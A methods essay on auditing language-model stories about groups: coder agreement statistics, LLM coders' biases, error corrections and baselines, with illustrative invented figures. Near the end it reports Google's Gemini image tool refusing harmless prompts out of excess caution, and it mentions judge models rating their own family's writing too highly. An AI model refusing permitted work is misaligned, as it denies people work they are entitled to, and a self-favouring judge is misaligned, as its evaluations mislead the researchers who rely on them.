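Here D(o) is the coders' actual disagreement, and D(e) is the disagreement expected if they had assigned codes by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. It works for any number of coders, for categories or scales, and for incomplete data. By convention, researchers rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from those with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

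Suppose, as an illustration, that two people read 100 stories for a rare trope. Both see it in two stories, and neither sees it in 92. They differ on the other six, three in each direction. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, the formula becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n(yes) × n(no)),

where n is the number of codes, d is the number of stories on which the coders differ, and n(yes) and n(no) count the codes of each kind. The coders assigned 200 codes, ten of them "yes", so alpha is 1 − (199 × 6)/(10 × 190), or about 0.37. They agreed on 94 percent of the stories, yet by the usual thresholds the auditor should discard the code.

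Gwet's AC1, which Döring and colleagues used for their image codebook, gives the opposite impression:

AC1 = (A − E)/(1 − E), with E = 2π(1 − π)

A is the share of stories on which the coders agree, E is the agreement expected by chance, and π is the average share of stories in which they see the trope. With A at 0.94 and π at 0.05, E is 0.095 and AC1 is about 0.93.

The two coefficients define chance agreement differently. Alpha defines it as how often two codes drawn at random from all the coders' codes would match. Since 95 percent of those codes are "no", two draws would match about 90 percent of the time, and the coders' 94 percent is only slightly better. In AC1, the chance term is largest when the categories are equally common and, as the methods guide *Qualitative Analysis* explains, shrinks when one category dominates. The table shows the effect, again with invented figures.

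| Stories out of 100 | Both see the trope | Coders differ | Neither sees it | Agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trope | 2 | 6 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Rare trope, one more story agreed | 3 | 5 | 92 | 95% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Common trope | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Statisticians have argued for years about which result is right. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes Krippendorff's example in defence of alpha. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease, and each finds one case, but not the same one. They agree on 998 people, and alpha is slightly below zero. Krippendorff thinks this is correct, because nobody should treat patients based on a test that never produced an agreed case. Gwet replies that a measure of agreement should be high when raters agree on almost everything, and that a test's ability to detect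 a rare trait is a separate question requiring other statistics. *Do not force agreement* (2016), another defence of AC1, objects that alpha's chance term falls as coding becomes harder, which implies that people guess less when they are unsure.

Krippendorff's argument is more relevant to an audit, because the auditor wants to make a claim about the stories that contain the trope. Each coder saw it in five stories, but only two of these were the same. The 92 stories in which neither coder saw it are weak evidence that either can recognise it. But an alpha based on ten "yes" codes is also fragile. As the table shows, agreement on one more story would raise it from 0.37 to 0.52.

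An auditor should therefore report the counts themselves (2, 3, 3 and 92 in the example) along with the name of any coefficient. The most informative single figure is the agreement on presence, which is the chance that one coder sees the trope in a story where the other has seen it. It is 40 percent in the example. Thresholds for alpha don't apply to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning about the benchmarks for kappa, an older coefficient that also drops when a category is rare. If only a few stories contain the trope, the coders need to read more stories to find out whether the rule works.

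The auditor should also calculate agreement separately for marked and unmarked stories. A rule for coding identity conflict might be easy to apply to stories that never mention sexuality and hard to apply to those that do, and a pooled coefficient would hide the difference.

### Three kinds of variation

A coder's judgments may change over time, as the coder gets tired or reinterprets a rule after reading hundreds of stories. Agreement between two coders measures only how consistent they are with each other. To measure whether one coder stays consistent, the auditor can give that coder some of the same stories again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones.

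Automated coders also change from version to version, as do the models that write the stories. Even without an update, a model may code the same story differently on a second run. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues recommend a temperature near zero to limit this variation. In González-Bustamante's test, most models were almost perfectly consistent at a temperature of zero, but GPT-4's consistency was still below an acceptable level.

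However, a model can code stories consistently and still be wrong. If it always mistakes a mention of a husband for identity conflict, five runs will agree perfectly on the same error. An auditor who treats those runs as five coders and reports a high alpha has measured only how consistently the model makes that mistake.

Stories from the same prompt also vary, and this variation is what the audit sets out to measure, not an error. In the illustrative audit, a prompt might produce identity conflict in ten of its 25 stories and a missed deadline in the rest. Two perfect coders would agree on every story and still record that mixture. Low agreement between coders weakens a finding, while wide variation between stories may be evidence that the portrayal is not narrow. The auditor therefore needs separate figures for each, and should compare two coders' codes only when they are for the same story.

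### How well language models code

Errors in single codes matter most when they change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one group of texts differs from another. With the best models, about 31 percent of the conclusions differed from those based on human codes. Conclusions drawn at random would have been wrong about 62 percent of the time. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some tasks on ideology and framing, and it was no lower for tasks on which human coders agreed closely.

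The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the risk is probably lower with current models. The study also found a problem that depends less on the models' ability. A researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no difference existed, by choosing among the models and a few wordings of the coding instructions. Auditors should therefore settle on the automated coder and its instructions before comparing groups, and report every version they tried.

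The main worry in an audit of portrayals is that a character's identity affects the codes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested this by changing only the first name in 211 short biographies. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about the person. Eighteen of them called people with Black names aggressive more often than people with white names, though the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points. The gap for self-discipline was 6 points in favour of white names. The models judged people with Asian names to be more intelligent but less confident.

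Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. On average, the models judged the African American Vernacular English version professional in tone 77 points less often and toxic 9 points more often. The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, but all 19 models showed the gap in professional tone. Models could therefore code two stories with the same plot differently if a Black character speaks in dialect in one and the dialogue is standard in the other.

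Törnberg argues that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal such effects. That is plainly true of a gap of one or two points, but a small sample could reveal a gap as large as the one for dialect if it includes dialect and the human coders don't share the prejudice. Auditors can also run the name test on their own stories by changing "husband" to "wife" in a sample of stories about gay men, coding both versions, and checking whether codes unrelated to sexuality change.

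*Agree to Disagree?* (Kathirgamalingam, Lind and colleagues, 2024) directly compares how people and models code racism. Kathirgamalingam's poster *Tracing Racism in Text Data* describes the design. The researchers used 360 articles from mainstream and far-right German news media. They asked 164 people to code 15 texts each as racist or not, and surveyed them about their own experiences and attitudes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o then coded the articles, both with a neutral prompt and while playing 16 personas that differed in education, age, experience of racism and contact with people affected by it.

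Overall, the models coded more text as racist than the people did, and they were especially sensitive to slurs, reports that linked crime with an outgroup, and migration figures. *Paying Attention to Marginalised Groups in Human and Computational Content Coding* (Bruns, 2024), a set of notes from a conference talk on the study, adds that GPT-4o was closer to the human coders on average but still differed from them systematically in reports on crime and migration. Both models are now old, but automated coders in general can match people well on average and still fail on the texts that matter most to a study of marginalised groups.

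*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence. It compared models with human annotators from different demographic groups, and found that disagreement among the annotators about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. This is compatible with Törnberg's result, which concerns how the people described in a text affect a model's codes rather than whose judgements the model matches.

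### When a model codes its own family's stories

Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers written by OpenAI's own models. The danger is that the coding model will share the writing model's patterns. If a model tends to end stories about gay employees with a manager praising their courage, a coder from the same family may classify that ending as ordinary and leave it out of the open category. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) notes that research on models as judges has also documented self-preference, in which a model rates its own writing too highly.

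There is little direct evidence that this affects descriptive codes, and a simple comparison can mislead. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models mark answers to biology questions and measured their accuracy with Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

| Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | Difference |
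|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 |

Gemma's answers were probably just harder to mark, since Mistral, which is from a different family, had almost the same difficulty marking them. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that Gemma can't judge its own family. Only the 0.06 gap between the two differences could be a family effect, and that is well within the margin of error.

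An auditor can use the same crossed design, in which models from two families each code stories from both families, and people code a sample of each family's stories. If this is too expensive, a coder from an unrelated family is the safer choice. Sojib and colleagues, for instance, had Claude code stories by Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because models from different companies also share many habits.

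### How small errors change a rare count

A coder's sensitivity is the share of stories with a feature that it correctly identifies. Its specificity is the share of stories without the feature that it correctly leaves unmarked. If θ is the true rate, the coder will count

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity).

Suppose that 5 percent of stories contain a scene in which a colleague humiliates the employee, and that the automated coder has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. In every 100 stories, it finds 4.5 of the five cases, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 95 stories, which adds 4.75. The measured rate is therefore 9.25 percent, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged stories contain no such scene. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above a third.

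Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models. It solves the equation for the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 gives back 0.05. The denominator is Youden's J. When J is near zero, small mistakes in the estimated error rates cause large mistakes in the result.

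Coding errors that occur at the same rates in both groups of stories shrink a gap between the groups but can't create one. In the invented example, identity conflict appears in 45 percent of marked stories and 1 percent of unmarked stories. With the error rates above, coders would record it in 43.3 percent and 5.9 percent, which reduces the difference from 44 points to about 37.

Coding errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between groups. Suppose a humiliating scene is equally common in stories about gay employees and in the comparison stories, but the coder sometimes mistakes a harmless remark about a man's husband for an insult. The coder's specificity is then lower for stories about gay employees, so the scene can seem more common in them.

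| Stories | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rate counted | After one shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 5% | 90% | 95% | 9.25% | 2.1% |
| About gay employees | 5% | 90% | 90% | 14% | 7.9% |

The audit would report that colleagues humiliate gay employees about one and a half times as often, although the true rates are identical. If the auditor estimates a single specificity of 92.5 percent from both sets and applies it to each, the false gap grows from 4.75 points to about 5.8 (last column), because the formula divides the unequal error by J. Fiedler found a real case in which a shared correction made the better of two models appear, with high confidence, to be the worse. Auditors therefore need to estimate the coder's errors separately for each group they compare.

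*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that even a coder with 95 percent accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to the variable under study. A coder can also get the total right while misclassifying many individual items. Kotte tested three small open models on tweets, 43 percent of which were hateful. One of them, Zephyr, estimated exactly 43.0 percent, but it had missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 24 percent of the harmless ones, and these errors happened to cancel out. The same error rates would not cancel out in a set of stories with a different true rate.

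### Correcting the count with a human-coded sample

To estimate the error rates of the automated coding, the auditor draws a random sample of stories from each group and has people code them without seeing the automated codes. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues report recommended sample sizes of 100 to 1,250 texts, depending on the task and the balance of categories. One rule they cite is to code at least 100 texts with two examples of the rarer category. Two examples are too few for a rare trope, because the estimated sensitivity can then only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

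The guide recommends having three coders work independently and deciding each code by majority vote. It advises against letting coders discuss their differences before the vote, since the more prestigious members of a group tend to get their way. Keeping only the stories on which all coders agreed would remove the difficult cases and make the automated coder look better than it is.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use these human codes. In the version called PPI++, which Fiedler compares with the older correction, the estimate is

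θ = H + λ(A(rest) − A(sample)).

H is the rate that the human coders found in the sample. A(sample) and A(rest) are the rates that the automated coder found in the same sample and in the remaining stories. Suppose the human coders find the scene in 5 percent of the sample, while the automated coder finds it in 10 percent of the sample and 9.25 percent of the rest. The sample probably contained slightly too many such scenes, so the estimate falls slightly below 5 percent. The weight λ depends on how closely the automated codes follow the human ones. If λ is 0.4, the estimate is 4.7 percent.

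The method affects how precise the result is. The table assumes 1,000 stories from one group, 200 of them coded by people, with the error rates from the first example. The margins are approximate and assume that the stories are unrelated.

| Method | Margin of error for a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Human codes for the 200 stories only | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.3 points |
| PPI++ | 2.5 points |

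Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the human codes alone, because it relies on a false alarm rate estimated from only about 190 stories. PPI++ is more precise, but the automated codes add only about as much information as 100 more human-coded stories would. Even with unlimited automatically coded stories, the gain would be equivalent to no more than about 140 human-coded stories, and a more accurate automated coder would help much more than a larger collection.

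Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which auditors need if they want to compare groups while allowing for the scenario or the model. In its simplest form, it replaces each story's code with

corrected code = a + (r/π)(h − a),

where a is the automated code and h the human one, r is 1 if a person coded the story and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the story was chosen for human coding. If people code one story in five and find a false alarm, its corrected code is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1), or −4. The number is meaningless for that one story, but it makes up for the similar errors nobody checked in the others, and the average comes out right. The auditor can oversample stories that are likely to contain a rare trope, as long as every story had a known chance of being selected. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*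 (2026) lists software for corrections of this kind.

Correcting for errors in automated labels can make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that two corrections, design-based supervised learning and a related method, reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no automated ones, the false positive rate was about 10 percent. An auditor who finds no difference after a correction should therefore report the confidence interval rather than conclude that the groups are portrayed alike.

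### Whether disagreement is error or information

All these methods correct the automated count towards what the human coders would have found. If those coders all miss the same kind of portrayal, the corrected count will be wrong in the same way. Majority voting can cause this error even when one coder notices the portrayal. If two straight coders and one gay coder read 100 stories, and only the gay coder finds 15 of them demeaning, the majority code will be "not demeaning" for all 100.

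There is a good argument for treating such disagreement as error, because content analysis is supposed to produce counts that another team can repeat, and that requires interchangeable coders. If results depend on who did the coding, readers can't tell whether two audits differ because of the models or because of the coders. Coders' identity also explains less than one might expect. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, annotators' demographics accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in labels for sexism, far less than the content of the tweets did.

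Kathirgamalingam, Lind and colleagues, by contrast, found that coders' experience or awareness of marginalisation systematically changed what they coded as racist. They therefore recommend "inclusive annotation", in which researchers deliberately recruit coders with such experience or awareness and accept more variation in the coding. A share of 8 percent is compatible with this view, since a small part of the total variation can be concentrated in the few texts where experience matters. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes experiments in the Netherlands and the United States in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances. It argues that researchers often confuse valid disagreement with bias from an unrepresentative group of annotators.

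How to handle disagreement between groups of coders depends on what they are coding. Whether a character's sexuality causes the main problem of the plot is a question about the text, and the codebook should include a clear rule for answering it. If gay and straight coders disagree, the rule is probably unclear. Whether a story is demeaning depends partly on the reader, and a single rate would hide whose reaction it describes. The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each group of coders.

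Auditors can also test whether coders disagree because different groups apply different standards or because the category is vague. If gay coders agree with one another at an alpha of 0.8, and straight coders do too, but pairs from different groups reach only 0.4, each group is consistently applying its own standard. If agreement is 0.4 both within and between groups, the category is vague for everybody. The test requires several coders from each group to read the same stories. With only one gay coder among three, auditors could not separate that person's opinions from those of the group.

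Telling a language model to answer as a gay reader does not reliably fill the gap. In the study of racism, personas changed the models' codes, but that doesn't show that the codes match what such readers would say. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* found that simple persona prompts often failed to bring models closer to human judgements. Ghosal and colleagues recruited LGBTQ+ people as raters, and there is not yet a good substitute for asking the people portrayed how a portrayal comes across to them.

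## What the portrayals should be compared with

Suppose the coders agree, and identity conflict is the main topic in 45 percent of the illustrative audit's stories about gay employees. The auditor needs a baseline to judge whether that share is too high. Auditors disagree about which baseline to use because each one reflects a different idea of a fair portrayal.

### Three comparisons of the same news broadcasts

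Researchers who study television news have also faced this problem. Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, analysed 116 local news programmes broadcast in the Los Angeles area in 1995 and 1996. They compared the groups with one another, each group's lawbreakers with its police officers, and the news with arrest and employment records.

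| Group | Perpetrators on the news | Arrests | Police officers on the news | Police officers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 37% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| Latino | 29% | 47% | 10% | 25% |
| White | 21% | 28% | 69% | 59% |

Whether the news overrepresented Latinos as criminals depends on the comparison. It showed 55 Latino perpetrators and 40 white ones, and about four Latino perpetrators for every Latino officer, which suggests that it linked Latinos with crime. But Latinos made up a much smaller share of perpetrators on the news than of people arrested, so compared with arrests, the news underrepresented them as criminals. All three comparisons suggested that the news overrepresented Black people as lawbreakers.

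Dixon and Linz acknowledge that arrest rates may reflect discrimination, but they had no other official figures on the race of perpetrators. If the police arrested Black people too readily, the news exaggerated Black crime by more than the 16 points in the table.

Such a result also applies only to the programmes sampled. The Illinois News Bureau reports that Dixon and Charlotte Williams, in a later study of national network and cable news, found that Black people were 19 percent of the violent perpetrators shown but 39 percent of those arrested.

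### Five baselines for one audit

Auditors of model-written stories can choose from at least five baselines. The table applies them to the illustrative audit. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Comparison figure | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 4% of employees are gay, but only 0.5% of protagonists in the unmarked stories are identifiably gay | The model tends to leave gay employees out |
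| Documented experience | 20% of gay employees had a conflict at work over their sexuality in the past year | Conflict is more than twice as common in the stories |
| Human-written fiction | People given the same marked prompts make identity conflict the main topic in 35% of stories | The model goes somewhat further than people do |
| The same prompt with another group or none named | 2% of stories about "a straight employee" and 1% of unmarked stories | The conflict depends almost entirely on the word "gay" |
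| The user's evident wish | None of the 40 prompts asks for identity conflict | The model added all of it |

### Population shares and the limits of head counts

Population figures are public, so anyone can check the comparison, as with the census ratios that Shieh's team calculated. They also set a modest standard, because a small group needs to appear in only a small share of stories, but models can still fall short of it. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 greatly overrepresented dominant castes and religions relative to their share of the population, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. They call this a winner-takes-all pattern. A low temperature could contribute to it, since it favours the likeliest characters even if the model has learned the right proportions.

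Someone still has to choose the population, and Gillespie's view that no amount of diversity is simply correct applies to that choice. A more serious limitation is that population shares show who appears but not how. Chen and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's share of male characters and a benchmark's:

average deviation = (1/N) Σ [P(model) − P(benchmark)]

Across the occupations compared, GPT-4o had 19 percentage points fewer male main characters than American labour statistics would predict, and 24 points fewer than people's ratings of the same jobs would predict. Changing the benchmark shifts every model's score by the same amount, about five points, so it doesn't change which model looks most skewed.

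Exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. Suppose, hypothetically, that men are 10 percent of nurses and 80 percent of engineers. If a model writes no male nurses and makes 90 percent of its engineers male, its average deviation is zero, even though it has exaggerated both stereotypes. In the real models, the surplus of women hid the fact that the ranking of jobs by share of women still followed stereotypes. *More of the Same*, by Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, reports a similar result for generated personas and biographies. Women outnumbered men across occupations, but the models still portrayed women and men differently.

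Chen and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias produced the surplus of women. In stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before such efforts were common, 82 percent of the protagonists were male. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training data.

### Accuracy about people's experience

Treating groups the same can be inaccurate. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model would be wrong to say that it applies equally to women. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 count any difference between groups as a fault. The paper argues that a fair model must account for the differences that matter and ignore the rest.

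Descriptive tests compare a model's output with the world as it is, while normative tests compare it with the world as it should be. Many benchmarks don't specify which comparison they make. When a model is given "The woman worked as" to complete, it's unclear whether the completion should match labour statistics or an ideal. Most story prompts have the same ambiguity, so an auditor who reports a bias has to state which standard the story should have met.

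The descriptive standard is clearly relevant to stories about gay employees. Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that queer people in India are more likely than others to face discrimination at work, and a model that never wrote about this discrimination would misrepresent their lives. However, survey figures don't translate directly into a share of stories. Suppose the 20 percent of gay employees in the invented survey each had two such conflicts during a year of 50 working weeks. A randomly chosen gay employee would then have a 0.8 percent chance of having one in a given week. Stories about one week could reasonably be compared with either figure, or with a higher one because writers choose eventful weeks.

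Auditors don't need an exact target if they adapt a design from Wang and colleagues, who pair questions where groups should be treated differently with questions where they should not. Half the prompts about a gay character could involve a discrimination complaint, and the other half a late report. A model that writes about prejudice in both halves is responding mainly to the word "gay", while one that does so in the first half but rarely in the second is responding to the situation.

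### The same animal story, written by people and by models

Human-written fiction is a fairer comparison than survey data in one respect, since human authors also prefer to write about eventful weeks. The comparison works best when people and models respond to the same prompt. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) did this with stories about talking animals, whose gender a writer has to invent or avoid. Earlier research had found more gender bias in stories about animals than in stories about people. Finkley and colleagues also expected that developers had not specifically trained their models to avoid bias in animal stories.

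Six models were asked to continue, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal says where it must go (for example, "I must go to the river") and then arrives. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a river, farm, kitchen or store. Each model wrote 50 stories for every combination of animal and destination at each of three temperatures (two for Claude), for a total of 23,800 stories. A program then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

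The human baselines come from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a project Walsh worked on with journalists. It covers more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. It also includes a survey in which 1,327 people completed the river version of the story, believing the study was about predictive tendencies. The last column of the table leaves out animals without a stated gender.

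| Source of the animals | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
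| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Survey participants, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

An auditor who counted only male animals would conclude that the models are less biased than the books, and slightly less biased than the survey participants on the river story. Counting female animals gives the opposite result. Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this compares stories across all four destinations with a survey about only the river. On the river story alone, the difference is nearly fivefold.

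The results varied little with temperature but a great deal with the animal. In the river stories, the models left 99 percent of birds and 89 percent of cats without a gender, compared with 64 and 53 percent in the survey. Birds and cats are two of the few animals that children's books more often make female, so neutral wording removed gender most often from the animals most likely to be female. Only eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear.

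The true share of female animals may be lower still. In a check of 200 stories, one in five of the program's female labels was wrong. The researchers then reviewed the neutral labels by hand but do not mention reviewing the female ones. If the same error rate holds throughout, the share is about 1.7 percent.

The human figures have limits too. The survey participants were readers of a data journalism site, and more of them identified as women than as men. The books are much longer than three sentences, which makes it harder for an author to avoid pronouns, so they are a poor baseline for how often the models stay neutral.

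### How to count an animal without a gender

Walsh suggests in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. The study can't confirm this, because it did not compare the models before and after they were trained to use such language. Whatever the cause, an auditor has to decide whether to count a bear described in gender-neutral language as a success, a missing female character, or neither.

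The answer depends partly on what readers imagine. If they picture a share q of the neutral animals as female, the share of female animals they encounter is

E = F + qN,

where F is the share of stories with an explicitly female animal and N the share with a neutral one. The table uses the river stories.

| Neutral animals that readers picture as female (q) | Models | Survey participants |
|---|---|---|
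| None | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| 25% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 50% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

If readers pictured 25 percent of neutral animals as female (q = 25 percent), they would assign gender in about the same proportion as survey participants did when they chose one. The models would match people only if readers pictured about 56 percent of neutral animals as female, which seems unlikely because no animal in the survey was more often female than male. But the size of the gap depends on how readers picture neutral animals, which Finkley and colleagues didn't study. An auditor should report all three categories, since a single percentage hides the assumption made about readers.

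A story can also use neutral wording without including nonbinary characters. The models almost never used singular "they" for an animal, and mostly used "it" or repeated the animal's name. The researchers support inclusive language but doubt that calling a pig "it" does much to make language more inclusive.

### When all the model's stories are alike

Comparing a model with human writers also helps avoid mistaking a general lack of variety for bias against one group. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that models' stories resemble one another much more than people's do, so a model's stories about one group may look narrow simply because all its stories do.

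To separate the two effects, the auditor needs stories written by people and by the model, both about the group and about people in general. The earlier invented audit found about 16 effective plots in a model's stories about gay employees and 31 in its unmarked stories. Suppose people given the same prompts produce 40 effective plots in stories about gay employees and 60 in unmarked stories.

| Writer | Stories about gay employees | Unmarked stories | Ratio |
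|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 plots | 60 plots | 0.67 |
| Model | 16 plots | 31 plots | 0.52 |

The model's stories have about half the range of the human stories for employees in general, and 40 percent for gay employees. Most of the narrowing is common to both groups, but it is greater for gay employees. The comparison is fair only if the four sets of stories are the same size. It also becomes less sensitive as a model's range shrinks. If all the model's unmarked stories had the same plot, its stories about gay employees could not be any narrower.

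*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters written by language models are more stylised than those written by people, and more likely to be dynamic. An auditor who finds that gay employees always learn a lesson should therefore check whether other characters do too.

Flat portrayals of a group can do harm even if the model writes every group that way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that flattening does particular harm to groups that have long been portrayed as one-dimensional. A reader who has read about hundreds of different straight accountants loses little from one more dull one, but the gay accountant may be the only one some readers ever come across.

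Different collections of human fiction can give different baselines. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared stories from *The New Yorker* with two other collections of human writing. The magazine's stories differed from both by more than two standard deviations on the paper's main measure of literary style. The measure of high emotional intensity was 41 percent for the magazine and 23 to 27 percent for the other two. An auditor checking whether a model writes too much distress could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which human stories they use for comparison.

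### The same prompt with another group or none named

Auditors who change only the group named in the prompt don't have to choose a population or a collection of fiction for comparison. They can also attribute the difference between the stories to the wording, which none of the other comparisons allows. The illustrative audit uses this baseline for that reason, and the comparison provides the strongest evidence that the word "gay" leads a model to write about conflict.

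The auditor still has to choose between a comparison that names another group and one that names none. Ghosal and colleagues found that in recommendation letters written by Gemma and Qwen, the topics of queer texts diverged about equally from both, so the choice would hardly have mattered. The two scores differed in some other settings, which is a good reason to include both comparisons.

Divergence can be low even when the portrayals are poor. A developer could eliminate the gap by training the model to ignore the word "gay", so that every story is about an employee whose private life never comes up. Gay characters would then have disappeared, much as female animals did from the river stories. Divergence can also be low because groups are portrayed equally poorly, as when nearly every nationality gets the same plot about a village festival.

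### The user's wish, and Gemini's false history

There is a good case for judging a story by what the person who asked for it had in mind, since people usually have something in mind when they ask. Google's Gemini image generator is an example of a product that pursued variety without regard to the request. In February 2024, Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to depict white people. Google soon stopped it from generating people, after complaints described in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

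Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The company had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting should get exactly what they asked for.

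A racially mixed group of German soldiers from 1943 might look balanced compared with the population of a modern city, but it is historically inaccurate. Wang and colleagues use this case to argue that developers had confused fair differentiation with prejudice. This is a good argument for putting accuracy ahead of parity when a request depends on facts. Fiction allows more freedom, since a user may want a fantasy with a Black Viking, but the user should make that choice.

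Raghavan's rule is less helpful for ordinary story prompts. A picture of football players can show a range of people, but a story about one employee has one protagonist, so a range can exist only across many users' stories. Someone who asks for "an employee" probably hasn't specified the character's sexuality, so the developer's default will determine it. Someone who asks for "a gay employee" has specified it, but not whether the plot should be about it. Auditors can learn something about what users want from real requests, especially when users ask for changes to a first draft.

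### Whether parity is enough

Some critics think that portrayals should do more than match the population or existing fiction. Finkley and colleagues want developers to distribute genders more equally among characters, including nonbinary and trans ones, instead of suppressing gender. A stronger argument is that a model's stories should offset imbalances in whatever else a child reads. About 32 percent of the gendered animals in the popular books are female. If half the gendered animals a child meets come from such books and half from a model, 68 percent of the model's would have to be female for the child to meet equal numbers of males and females.

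The calculation is sound, but no developer knows what else a given child reads. Chen and colleagues also warn that deliberately overrepresenting a group can create new stereotypes, such as the idea that women dominate jobs they don't. A reasonable compromise is to aim for more than present population shares when the request leaves the character open, and to follow the user or the historical record when it doesn't. This standard is a value judgement, so an audit can test whether a model meets it but can't prove that it is right.

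The baseline should therefore match the claim. To claim that a model leaves a group out, an auditor needs unmarked prompts and either population shares or human stories. To claim that the model portrays a group differently from others, the auditor needs the same prompt with only the group changed. Claiming that the stories are unrealistic requires evidence about people's lives, and claiming that they don't fit what users ask for requires users' actual requests. Auditors should choose the baseline before they see the results and, like Dixon and Linz, publish the other comparisons even when those support a different conclusion.
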